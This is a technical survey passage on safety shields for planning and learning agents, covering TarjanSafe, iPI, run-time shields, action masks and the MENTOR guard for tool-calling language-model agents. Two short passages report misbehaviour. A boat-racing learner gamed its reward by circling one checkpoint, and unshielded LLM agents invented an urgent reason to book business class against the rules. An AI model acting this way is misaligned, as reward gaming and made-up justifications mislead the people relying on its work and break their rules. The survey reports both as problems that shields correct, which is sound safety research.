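Often we only want to know whether one state is safe. TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues developed, checks this by depth-first search. It follows one action and one outcome at a time and backs up when it meets a fail state. If one outcome of an action is unsafe, it tries the next action, and if every action has an unsafe outcome, it permanently marks the state as unsafe. If an outcome leads back to a state on the current path, the search provisionally accepts that outcome, since repeating a cycle of safe states is a way to stay safe.

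Suppose the search examines (dock, dirty, 5), tries the thorough policy's action first in every state, and looks at a successful scrub before a failed one. It follows Go and then Scrub. If the scrub works, the robot gets home with 1 or 2 units of battery. If it fails, the robot is in (room, dirty, 3), where the thorough policy scrubs again. The second scrub could lead to (room, clean, 2), where Return could empty the battery. The search therefore marks (room, clean, 2) as unsafe, rejects the second scrub and tries Return instead. This takes the robot to the dock, where Charge leads back to the starting state. The search has found the cautious policy after visiting 10 of the 24 states.

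TarjanSafe would have been even quicker if it had tried Charge first. Charging a full battery leads back to the same state, so visiting that one state would have been enough to prove the start safe. Short safe cycles like this are common and explain much of TarjanSafe's speed. In the best case, it visits only the states that the smallest safe policy can reach.

The search's weakness is that it cannot always record a state as safe when it accepts it. A state accepted because of a cycle is safe only if the earlier states on that cycle are safe too, and the search is still examining those. The affected states form a strongly connected component, a group in which every state can lead to every other. TarjanSafe is named after Robert Tarjan's algorithm for finding such groups. The search can record the first state it entered in the group as safe only when it finishes with that state. Until then,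 it may have to examine the other states again each time it meets them on a new path.

Schmalz and Jain built an example in which TarjanSafe follows exponentially many paths. An action in the start state leads to one of the two states in layer 1. Each of those has one action, which may lead to either state in layer 2, and so on. Both states in the last layer lead to a final state, which leads back to the start. With *d* layers there are only 2*d* + 2 states, but 2ᵈ paths from the start to the final state. All the states belong to one strongly connected component, so TarjanSafe cannot record anything until the end and follows every path. With 30 layers, it follows more than a billion paths through 62 states. This work is unnecessary because the example has no fail states.

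### Correcting a policy step by step

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, is designed to keep the speed of forward search without the repeated work. It is a form of policy iteration, which starts with some policy and improves it in passes. In each pass, iPI examines the states that the current policy can reach, each at most once. If every action in a state may lead to an unsafe state, iPI permanently marks that state as unsafe. If the policy's current action may lead to an unsafe state but another action would not, iPI switches to the other action. It stops when the policy no longer leads to any state marked unsafe, or when the starting state is marked unsafe.

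For the robot, we can start from the thorough policy. The first pass finds that the room states with 1 or 2 units left are unsafe. We therefore have to change one decision, so that the robot returns instead of scrubbing when it has 3 units left. A second pass confirms that the corrected policy is safe.

One pass is not always enough, even if it ends without rejecting the starting state. Suppose the search provisionally accepts state *B* because its action leads back to state *A*, which the search is still examining. If *A* then turns out to be unsafe, *B* may be unsafe too. But the search does not examine *B* again in the same pass, so it may build a policy that goes through *B*, a mistake that the next pass corrects.

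Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state as unsafe, so there can be no more passes than states. This bound gives the worst case for iPI in the following table.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of fail states | number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | states reachable under the smallest safe policy | exponential in the size of the state space |
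| iPI | states reachable under the smallest safe policy | number of transitions times number of states |

Schmalz and Jain state that TarjanSafe's worst case is at least 2ᵐ for a problem with *m* actions. Their layered example has 2*d* + 2 actions and 2ᵈ paths, so it supports a bound of only about the square root of 2ᵐ, which is still exponential.

### The tests

Schmalz and Jain compared iPI with TarjanSafe on larger versions of the problems that Jain and colleagues had used. These include stacking blocks, transporting packages, and control tasks such as balancing a pendulum. The states to classify came from running learned policies, and each run of the comparison was limited to 15 minutes and 12 GB of memory. They left out Prop-U because it ran out of memory.

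On these problems the two algorithms performed about equally well, and iPI decided almost all the states within a second. The order in which iPI tried the actions made little difference to the search. Using the learned policy's preferences or a random order was slightly slower than using the order in the model, because sorting the actions took extra time.

The result was different for the new problem, Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies from left to right past fixed obstacles. The bird chooses to move up or down, and each move may also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand edge, it starts again on the left. A safe policy has to keep the bird flying through this loop forever, and many paths through the loop share positions, as in the layered example. For safe states, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially compared with iPI's. For unsafe states there was no significant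 difference, because a search can often prove that a state is unsafe long before it has followed every path.

Schmalz and Jain designed Flappy Bird to expose the weakness of TarjanSafe, so the result shows that the worst case can occur in a fairly natural task, but not how often it does. They also did not test FOND planners on the version with an artificial goal, partly because the test problems are in a different modelling language. The failure conditions in all the tests concern single states. Shields with monitor fluents would give these algorithms larger state spaces, and nobody has yet measured how well they perform on those.

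### Finding the fault in a learned policy

Work on these algorithms began with policies that come from machine learning instead of a planner. A typical learned policy is a neural network trained with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for failing. It may perform well on average, but training doesn't guarantee that it is safe. If it fails, the developers want to know which decision caused the failure.

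*Debugging a Policy* (2022) proposed, for classical planning, that a failure should count as a "bug" only if another policy would have done better. Jain and colleagues apply this idea to safety under unpredictable outcomes. They call a state a bug if it is safe but the learned policy may fail from there. Finding a bug does not identify the policy's mistake, because every earlier state on the same path may be a bug too. They therefore define a *fault* as a safe state together with the policy's action in it, where that action has at least one unsafe outcome.

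The thorough robot illustrates the difference. In one execution, its battery goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 0. The violation happens on the way home, when the robot has no other action available. The first three states are all bugs, since the cautious policy would have been safe if started in any of them, but the only fault is the decision to scrub with 3 units left.

Any failing execution that begins in a safe state contains a fault, because at some point it must move from a safe state to an unsafe one. Jain and colleagues look for this transition in three stages.

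A reasonably good policy seldom fails when outcomes are random. "Shielding in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning" therefore presents a method that simulates the policy and picks the outcomes that seem to bring it closest to failure, according to a rough distance measure. The experiments ran five versions of this method 1,000 times on each test problem. On most problems with unpredictable outcomes, the guided versions found many more failing executions than random choice. The versions that looked furthest ahead found the most but took much longer. No version found a failure in the blocks problems.

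The bug-checking experiments took up to 1,000 states per problem from the failing executions and tested whether each was safe. Value iteration, which updates the values of all states, nearly always ran out of memory. TarjanSafe was the most effective method overall and decided most states in a fraction of a second. LRTDP, a search method from probabilistic planning, did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state was unsafe.

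The last stage locates the fault by going through a failing execution from end to beginning, reusing earlier results. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the executions, and exactly one in almost all of these. The remaining cases need not be failures of the method, since an execution that starts in an unsafe state may contain no fault.

Jain and colleagues also tried a restricted test, which asks whether the policy could be safe if it departed from its usual choices at most once or twice in any execution. They expected this to be faster than the full search, but it was often slower at proving states safe, and it missed many bugs. In the cleaning task, for example, no fixed number of departures is enough to keep the thorough robot safe, because it must change the same decision on every trip and there is no limit to the number of trips. The restricted test did help in some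 cases where the full search took a long time to prove a state unsafe, although a state that fails the restricted test may still be safe.

### From faults to repairs

Once developers know which decisions are faulty, they can change them. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, does this for policies made of decision trees. Each tree sends a state through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and takes the available action with the highest total. The repair changes the scores as little as possible so that the policy no longer chooses the faulty action in any of the listed states. The new choice could be faulty too, so the method searches for further failures and repeats the repair.

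Many states share the same leaves, so a repair can also correct faults that the search has not found. In one problem, a truck moves along a line, may fail to brake, and must not run off the end. The original policy was unsafe from every starting state in the test sample. After repairs based on 11,349 faults, it was unsafe from 1.2 per cent of those states and reached the goal in 98.8 per cent of simulated executions, up from none. When Cascioli and colleagues corrected only the listed states, the policy was still unsafe from 95.3 per cent of starting states. For six of the repaired policies, a separate verification program proved that no execution could fail.

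Most repairs did not make policies worse at reaching the goal, but some repairs in the blocks problems did. In one of these problems, the share of unsafe starting states fell from 1.3 per cent to zero, but the share of executions that reached the goal also fell, from about 92 to 37 per cent. The repaired policy had started looping through safe states without reaching the goal.

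## How does a shield that acts at run time differ from one built into the plan?

Shielded planning builds the rule into the policy, so the agent doesn't need to be monitored while it acts. A learned policy isn't guaranteed to follow the rule, and repairing it can make it worse at reaching its goal. Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and add a component that checks each action just before the agent takes it. Outside planning, researchers usually call this component a shield.

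A run-time shield for the battery rule would correct the thorough robot's one mistake by sending it back to the dock when it proposes to scrub with 3 units left. The robot would then behave exactly like the cautious one, even though its policy is unchanged.

### From circuits to learning agents

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first shields, which were for electronic hardware. Engineers often can't prove that a circuit obeys its safety rules, either because it is too complex or because another company made it and keeps the source code secret. A shield is a small extra circuit that reads the main circuit's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when necessary to keep the safety rules. The shield depends only on a few critical rules, so the same one works for any circuit design.

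One example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield has to remember the previous lights to enforce this last rule.

Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running programs could halt the program, insert or suppress actions, or hold actions back until they proved safe. Traffic lights must always show a signal, so their shield has to correct an output immediately, without knowing the next input.

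When a shield corrects an output, it can be unclear which output the circuit should have produced, a problem that planning doesn't have. Suppose the farm road has green and the circuit turns both lights green. The shield can keep green for the farm road only, or turn both lights red. The circuit's later outputs may count as errors under one of these corrections but not the other. Bloem and colleagues follow the principle "innocent until proved guilty": the shield keeps track of both possibilities and registers a second error only if the next output is illegal under both. After an error, the shield may deviate from the circuit for at most *k* steps. If another error occurs during that time, it still enforces the rules but stops trying to stay close to the circuit's outputs. For the traffic lights, *k* = 1 was enough.

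In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shielding to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent may break a rule many times before learning to obey it. A shield enforces the rule both during and after training.

The hardware shield needs no model of the world because its design assumes that any input can occur at any time. That assumption is too pessimistic for a learning agent, whose observations depend on its own actions. If a shield for a water tank had to allow for the tank emptying in an instant, it could never guarantee anything. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added a model of the environment.

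### Building the shield as a game

Their construction has four steps:

1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton. It reads the observations and actions one at a time and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which rejects sequences that can't happen. It needs to cover only what matters for the rule.
3. Combine the two into a game, whose states are pairs of automaton states. The environment chooses observations and the agent chooses actions. The agent loses if the rule automaton reaches its error state while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction describes.
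4. Solve the game, using the backward calculation that finds unsafe states. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that can't lead to a state from which the agent might be forced to lose.

A shielded FOND problem already contains the material for this construction. The monitor fluents do the work of the safety automaton, and the domain serves as the abstraction. For the cleaning robot with capacity 5, the result includes these entries:

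| State | Possible actions | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| (dock, dirty, 5) | Go, Charge | Go, Charge |
| (dock, dirty, 2) | Go, Charge | Charge |
| (room, dirty, 4) | Scrub, Return | Scrub, Return |
| (room, dirty, 3) | Scrub, Return | Return |

The main example in Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that does not appear in the rule, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and bring the tank from 93 to 99. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

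### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is not allowed. In (room, dirty, 3), a preemptive shield would offer the robot only Return, while a post-posed shield would substitute Return if the robot chose Scrub.

With a preemptive shield, a learning agent trains as if the environment had fewer actions. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that can't take a list of allowed actions as input. During training, though, the designer must choose whether to punish the agent for proposing a rejected action or give it the reward from the substitute action. If the agent receives the substitute's reward, it may keep proposing forbidden actions indefinitely, since they turn out well. Punishment doesn't guarantee a safe final policy either, so the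 shield has to stay in place after training.

An agent can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked one that is allowed. In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while another robot circled the centre. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the best route. In all the experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster.

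### Blocking as little as possible

A shield that allowed the cleaning robot only to charge would be safe but useless, so we want the safe shield that forbids the least. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines this property for strategies that give a set of permitted actions after each history. Such a strategy is winning if it always permits at least one action and every execution it permits obeys the rule. It is *maximally permissive* if it also permits every execution that any other winning strategy permits.

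For a safety rule, such a strategy exists whenever the agent can obey the rule at all, and step 4 above computes it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, in which the action could lead to a violation. The shield may therefore forbid actions that are safe in the real environment. For example, it would stop the robot from scrubbing a second time even if the trip home always took 1 unit of charge.

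A maximally permissive strategy for reaching a goal does not always exist. The robot still reaches its goal if we let it make one trip without scrubbing, or a hundred. But if we permit every finite number of such trips, we also permit the robot to go on forever without scrubbing, and then it may never reach the goal. This is one reason most run-time shields enforce only safety and leave the goal to the agent.

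### The same rule in a plan and at run time

| | Shielded planning | Run-time shield |
|---|---|---|
| Who pursues the goal? | the planner, which finds one policy for both goal and rule | the agent, while the shield enforces only the rule |
| How far ahead does the check look? | as far as the goal | one step, using safe states computed with no limit on the number of steps |
| What must someone compute beforehand? | a policy for one starting state and one goal | the allowed actions in every state the agent might reach |
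| What happens when the agent is blocked? | the planner tries another action before the agent does anything | the agent picks an allowed action, or the shield picks one |

Leaving the goal to the agent lets it pursue aims that nobody has modelled. In the water tank, the energy needed for heating depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent uses trial and error to find a level that needs little energy. A planner would need that relationship in its model.

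The shield has to cover more of the agent's possible behaviour than a plan does, but it can leave out facts that matter only for the goal. The battery shield doesn't depend on whether the room is clean, so it needs 12 states instead of 24. It also remains valid if the robot gets a new goal or policy.

The disadvantage appears when we reduce the robot's capacity to 4. Whenever the thorough robot reaches the room and proposes to scrub, the shield sends it back to the dock, where it charges and sets out again. This cycle repeats forever. The robot always has an allowed action and never breaks the rule, but the room stays dirty. Before the robot left the dock, a planner given the same task would report that no compliant policy exists.

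### Writing the conditions by hand

In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024), the designer writes a PPLTL formula for each action, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true of the history so far. The method needs neither the game nor a model of the environment. The mask tracks the past much as monitor fluents do, so its memory grows at most exponentially with the length of the formulas, while a shield made from a future-time formula can be doubly exponential in size.

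Instead, the designer has to work out the consequences. For the water tank, Varricchione and colleagues give these two formulas, where *open* and *closed* describe the current setting of the valve:

- Open: *level* ≤ 93 ∧ (*closed* → Y *closed* ∧ YY *closed*)
- Close: *level* ≥ 4 ∧ (*open* → Y *open* ∧ YY *open*)

The designer must now calculate the numbers 93 and 4 and supply them as inputs. If a stronger pump raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, the designer would have to notice that 93 should become 90. With a game-based shield, the designer would only have to change the inflow in the model and solve the game again.

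The method also assumes that the agent always has at least one permitted action, but the tank formulas can easily break this assumption. Suppose the controller can only set the valve to open or closed, and it opens the valve at 93 litres. A second later the tank may hold 95. The first formula then forbids keeping the valve open, and the second forbids closing it so soon. To avoid this, the limits of 93 and 4 should apply only when the setting changes. A valve that is already open can stay open up to 97 litres, and one that is already closed can stay closed down to 2.

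The same problem can arise with the cleaning robot. A designer who considers only the immediate outcomes of each action would derive the same preconditions as the regression encoding, which can leave the robot stuck in the room. The right mask requires 4 units for both Go and Scrub and adds no condition to Return or Charge.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that every shield has an equivalent mask, provided that the mask's formulas can refer to the states of the shield's environment model. But their proof derives the formulas from a finished shield, so it doesn't help a designer who wants to avoid building one.

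Masks work well when the rule is already about actions. In one experiment, a boat on a circular track earns 3 points for each checkpoint it enters clockwise and loses 1 point per step. An ordinary learner moved back and forth over one checkpoint to collect points instead of completing laps. The mask allows a move to the west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one, written in PPLTL as ¬(*north* ∨ *west*) S (*south* ∨ *east*). Similar formulas cover the other directions. The masked learner completed its laps correctly. Blocking moves was enough because, with the loophole closed, the reward encouraged the boat to keep moving forward.

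### Rules about rates of change

A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked, but not if moving fast. Many physical rules limit how quickly something changes, which can't be seen from a single position. Cano and colleagues build shields for such rules in a game where each action has a set of possible next states, as in a FOND domain.

They measure change as the difference between successive positions. With one time unit per step, the speed at time *t* is *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁, and the acceleration is the change in speed, *s*ₜ − 2*s*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ₋₂. A rule of order *k* concerns the *k*-th difference and depends on the last *k* + 1 states. Conversely, any condition on *k* + 1 consecutive states can be written as a rule of order *k*. The version of the robot's battery interval rule with a grace period at the start is therefore of order 3. These rules can be written in PPLTL with at most *k* nested "yesterdays",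 so they could serve as shields in planning too.

The obvious construction treats each sequence of *k* + 1 states as one state of a larger game. Cano and colleagues show that *k* states are enough, because the possible next state supplies the last one. For some rules, no shield can work with fewer. In their proof, the environment reveals a 0 or a 1, and the agent passes through a corridor of identical cells and must then repeat the digit. If the shield's memory is one step too short, it contains only corridor cells by the end, so the shield cannot determine which digit is correct.

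For |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, the calculation takes time proportional to at most |*S*|ᵏ⁺¹ × |*A*|, so each additional order multiplies the worst case by the number of states. Most sequences of states can't occur, though, because a car can move only a short distance per step. One test uses a grid of 41 by 41 positions and limits speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The grid has about 4.75 billion sequences of three positions, but the car moves at most 5 cells in each direction per step, so it can drive through at most about 2.2 million of them.

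When the rules form a hierarchy, the shield can be computed in stages. The method first finds the sequences that are safe for the lower-order rules, then considers only extensions of those. For example, if a car can't avoid breaking the speed limit from some sequence of positions, the method doesn't need to examine its acceleration there.

| Test | *k* + 1 states stored | *k* states stored | In stages |
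|---|---|---|---|
| 41 × 41 positions, rules up to order 3 | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 471 × 121 positions, rules up to order 4 | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |

In the larger test, the stages removed about 90 per cent of the candidates and cut memory use from 2.5 gigabytes to 1. Working in stages gave no consistent advantage when the lower-order rules excluded nothing, and none of the three methods solved one such problem within the 60-second limit.

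### Rules about numbers

Cano and colleagues still need a finite list of positions. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, handle rules about integers and other data with infinitely many possible values. In their running example, the environment supplies a whole number *x* at each step, the agent answers with a whole number *y*, and there are two rules:

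- If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9.
- If *x* is at least 10, the current *y* must not exceed *x*.

Suppose *x* is 5 and then 10, and the agent's second answer is 11. The first rule requires an answer above 9, and the second rule requires an answer of at most 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both.

The rules contain only three comparisons (*x* < 10, *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x*), so the game doesn't have to list every value of *x*, which would be impossible. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and works out which combinations the agent can bring about for a given *x*. If *x* is 9, for example, exactly one of *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x* is true, whatever *y* the agent chooses. The possible values of *x* fall into three classes (below 9, exactly 9, and 10 or more), and within a class the agent always has the same options.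 This leaves a finite game, which ordinary tools can solve. At run time, the shield identifies the class of the current *x* and converts the solution back into a number.

If the environment can force a violation, no shield exists. This happens easily, because the environment may choose any inputs that the formula doesn't exclude. If the robot's battery level were such an input, the environment could set it to 0. To prevent this, the designer would have to describe in the formula how the battery drains, whereas a planning domain describes it through its actions. Rodríguez and colleagues also show how to choose the best replacement for a given objective when several numbers are allowed.

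### Is blocking enough?

The capacity-4 robot shuttles back and forth because its shield rejects bad actions but does not promote good ones. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) removes unsafe actions and also raises the probability of actions that bring the agent closer to a required result. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly it does this, so a robot can follow its own preferences most of the time and head for the charging station when its battery is low.

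*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language-model agents that carry out office procedures by calling software tools. One example is a manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full.

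MENTOR turns the manual into temporal formulas and the formulas into a game. The agent chooses a tool call, and the tool's result is the unpredictable outcome. For example, a distance check may return more or less than 500 km, and a booking may fail. In this game, a call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and *progressing* if it advances an open duty. Ending the task also counts as a call and is unsafe until a booking has succeeded, so the shield now enforces the goal too.

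When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests a call that would be allowed. If the agent asks for business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason in this situation. The agent may still make safe calls that achieve nothing, but it is then reminded what remains to be done. A second version of the shield, for models whose word-by-word probabilities are accessible, also acts while the model is writing, suppressing unsafe calls and favouring those that make progress.

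The main tests used four sets of tasks from the benchmark MANTRA and two from AgentOrca. Each agent attempted each task five times, and the score is the percentage of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of independent runs would pass all five only a third of the time. These are some of the results for the version that gives advice as text:

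| Tasks | Agent | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrca, bank | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0 | 76 |
| AgentOrca, bank | Qwen3.6 (27B) | 82 | 90 |
| MANTRA, operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62 | 77 |
| MANTRA, airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34 | 61 |
| MANTRA, retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 26 |

The standard errors are mostly between 4 and 7 points, so the gains in the second and last rows could be due to chance.

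We can see what guidance adds by comparing MENTOR with AgentSpec, an earlier tool that blocks calls without suggesting alternatives. Anand and colleagues used the same procedure to write the rules for both. The scores below come from a slightly smaller set of MANTRA tasks.

| Agent and tasks | No shield | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, operations | 28 | 19 | 58 |
| Qwen3, airline | 30 | 35 | 55 |
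| Qwen3, retail | 15 | 33 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6, operations | 60 | 77 | 70 |

Blocking alone was little help to the weaker agent, Qwen3, on the first two sets of tasks, but it worked about as well as MENTOR on the retail tasks. The stronger Qwen3.6 scored slightly higher with blocking alone on the operations tasks, perhaps because it could find a permitted call by itself. Transcripts from the weaker agents support this explanation. On one business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent then booked no flight. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because AgentSpec interprets the tools' text with fixed keywords while MENTOR uses a language model.

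Advice also fails if the agent ignores it. Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated blocked calls on MANTRA despite the suggestions, and the version that acts while the model writes helped more there. MENTOR also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. On MANTRA, it stops enforcing open duties after 25 calls so that a stuck agent can end the task.

FOND planning assumes that the agent sees which outcome occurred. MENTOR has to infer the outcome from text, so a language model, the *labeler*, reads the request and the tools' replies and assigns labels such as "500 km or more". A wrong label puts the shield in the wrong state of the game, where it may block the right call or allow a forbidden one. On one set of MANTRA tasks, Qwen3 passed all three runs in 80 per cent of cases with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but in at most 7 per cent with any of five open models without special training. With a small open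 model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the figure was 68 per cent. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

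## What can be done when no compliant plan exists or the model is wrong?

With a battery capacity of 4, no policy can guarantee that the cleaning robot both reaches its goal and obeys the battery rule. A planner that looks only for compliant solutions returns nothing, but the robot still has to act. Its designer can weaken the goal, the rule or the assumptions about outcomes, but only some of these changes leave the rule absolute.

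### Best-effort policies

A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other succeeds, and in at least one more. An environment here is a fixed way of choosing the outcome after every history.

A best-effort policy always exists, as *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves for temporal goals. The proof starts from any policy, finds a history after which it does worse than it could, and replaces the policy from that point on with a better one. Repeating this leads to a best-effort policy in the limit. If the goal concerns a single state, the agent can follow a strong policy where one exists, a weak policy where only a weak one exists, and do anything once the goal is out of reach.

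To use this at capacity 4, we can set the objective to "reach the goal without ever emptying the battery". The robot then charges fully, goes out, scrubs once and returns, repeating this until the room is clean. Each trip home may empty the battery, so the rule is no longer absolute.

Best-effort planning may take such risks even when it doesn't have to. At capacity 5, the cautious policy complies with the rule and reaches the goal under fairness. But best-effort planning doesn't assume fairness, so a policy that scrubs up to twice per trip is also best-effort, because it can succeed in an environment where only the second scrub of the first trip works and the cautious policy never succeeds. Under the two-scrub policy, the robot may also return with an empty battery. A planner should therefore look for a compliant strong-cyclic solution first.

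The choice of encoding also matters, because the three shield encodings have the same strong and strong-cyclic solutions but different weak ones. At capacity 4, violation detection allows the lucky trip home with 2 units, while regression forbids it. Under regression, no execution reaches the goal, so every policy counts as best-effort, including one that leaves the robot stuck in the room.

### How FONDANT finds them

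*FONDANT* describes a planner for strong and best-effort policies. In its input, preconditions and goals can require facts to be true but not to be false, so extra true facts cannot make a goal harder to reach. The planner can therefore describe a large set of states by the smallest sets of facts that are enough for success. For example, if being in a clean room with 3 units of battery is enough, the state of the other rooms doesn't matter.

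The search for a strong policy works backward:

1. Start with the facts in the goal.
2. Choose an action and, for each of its outcomes, a set found earlier that the outcome helps to bring about. Combine the action's precondition with the facts in those sets that the outcomes do not supply themselves.
3. Save the new set with its action and a number showing when the planner found it. Drop older sets that contain the new one from further search.
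4. Repeat until there are no new sets, or until one covers the starting state.

The agent finds the lowest-numbered set whose facts are all true and takes the action saved with it. Every outcome of that action leads to a lower-numbered set, so the agent must reach the goal. If no strong policy exists from the start, the planner searches again, this time for a weak policy, which needs only one good outcome per action.

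FONDANT solved all 213 test problems that had a strong solution, each in under 13 seconds. The planners PR2 and FOND-SAT solved 204 and 162 of them. On 47 problems published with an earlier best-effort planner, BeSyftP, FONDANT answered 46 and BeSyftP answered 34. On the problems both answered, FONDANT took 0.3 seconds on average and BeSyftP took 75 seconds. However, 36 of the 46 problems had a strong solution and only 8 required a weak policy, so the tests mostly measured ordinary strong planning.

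### Putting the rule first

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, keep the most important objective separate from the others. The user lists objectives in tiers, each of which includes the previous tier and adds to it. At every step, an *adaptive* policy guarantees the highest tier it can and, among the ways of doing so, chooses one that keeps the highest possible further tier achievable. If a lucky outcome makes it possible to guarantee a higher tier, the policy does so from then on.

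In one example, a robot must clean an office, preferably also a laboratory, and ideally the laboratory first. The laboratory lies behind gates that the building manager may close at any time. Under the adaptive policy, the robot cleans the office first, by a route that avoids the gates, and then goes to the laboratory if the gates are open. Under a best-effort policy for cleaning both rooms, the robot could start with the laboratory and get locked in before it reached the office.

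For our robot, tier 1 can be "the battery is never empty" and tier 2 can add "the room is clean and the robot is docked at the end". At capacity 4, the robot can guarantee tier 1 by staying at the dock, but any scrub would put that guarantee at risk. The adaptive policy therefore never breaks the battery rule and never scrubs, so the room stays dirty.

Tiers help more when luck can improve the robot's position before it has to take a risk. Suppose Go sometimes uses no energy, so the robot may arrive with all 4 units. It can then scrub once and still get home with at least 1. An adaptive policy would scrub only if the robot arrives with 4 units and otherwise go straight home, so it would never break the rule and might still finish the job.

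The method solves one game for each objective and one for each pair, so the number of games grows with the square of the number of objectives. For each pair, it looks for actions that have at least one outcome leading toward both objectives and no outcome that endangers the lower-tier one. De Giacomo and colleagues prove the method correct but report no experiments.

No published method is designed to combine a hard PPLTL shield with a best-effort goal. Multi-tier goals come closest, because LTLf can express every PPLTL shield, although the translated formula may be much longer. A designer could also build the combination from existing parts by finding the unsafe states, removing every action that might lead to one, and giving the reduced problem to a best-effort planner. If the starting state is safe, every policy for it can obey the shield indefinitely, and at least one is best-effort.

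A designer can also write fallbacks by hand. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) covers specifications that combine rules for every prefix of an execution with goals that at least one prefix must satisfy. A goal may depend on a trigger, such as "clean the room if someone has installed the large battery". The agent must still guarantee the whole specification, so the designer has to foresee which goals will be impossible.

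### Guaranteeing as much as possible

Some objectives have no natural order. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, give each objective a weight and define two ways to get the most value:

- *Max-guarantee* synthesis chooses in advance the set of objectives with the greatest total weight that the agent can guarantee together.
- *Max-observation* synthesis maximises the total weight achieved in the worst case, but which objectives the agent achieves may depend on the environment.

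Suppose a robot can take a path that always leads to Room 1, or one where the environment decides whether it visits Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. With equal weights, max-guarantee synthesis chooses the first path, because Room 1 is the only room the robot can guarantee in advance. Max-observation synthesis chooses the second, because it always leads to two rooms. An incremental version also raises its target if the execution goes better than the worst case.

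When objectives are weighted, the agent may break a safety rule to achieve other goals. For example, it would break a rule with weight 0.5 if that were the only way to achieve two goals with weight 0.3 each. To prevent this, the user can specify a set of objectives that every solution must guarantee.

Even that may not protect a safety rule for the whole execution. Cao and colleagues count an objective as achieved as soon as some prefix of the agent's trace satisfies the formula. "The battery is never empty" is already true of the first prefix, so the robot could achieve this objective at the start and drain the battery later. If a single prefix must satisfy both the rule and a goal, the rule holds until the end of that prefix, but the robot has to stop there for the guarantee to last.

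Cao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,145 specifications that no agent can fully guarantee, with 2 to 50 objectives each. Within 300 seconds, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 and the basic max-observation method solved 1,005. Max-observation achieved a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases. Max-observation can be slow because many combinations of objectives may reach the same value; for example, there are 4,845 ways to choose 16 objectives out of 20.

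### Assuming more about the outcomes

A planner can also keep both the goal and the rule but assume a less hostile environment. In the cleaning task, it can treat Scrub as fair and Return as adversarial. Rodriguez and colleagues also allow conditional fairness assumptions, written *A*/*B*, where *A* and *B* are sets of actions. If the agent takes an action from *A* infinitely often in some state, and actions from *B* only finitely often, then each outcome of the action from *A* must follow infinitely often. Such an assumption can express, for example, that taking blocks off a pile eventually clears it unless the agent keeps putting blocks back.

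Under fairness assumptions, a plan is no longer guaranteed to succeed against certain kinds of endless bad luck. The shield can still hold without exception, because it also applies to unfair traces. For the same reason, fairness cannot help the robot at capacity 4, where a single trip home that uses too much of that capacity breaks the rule.

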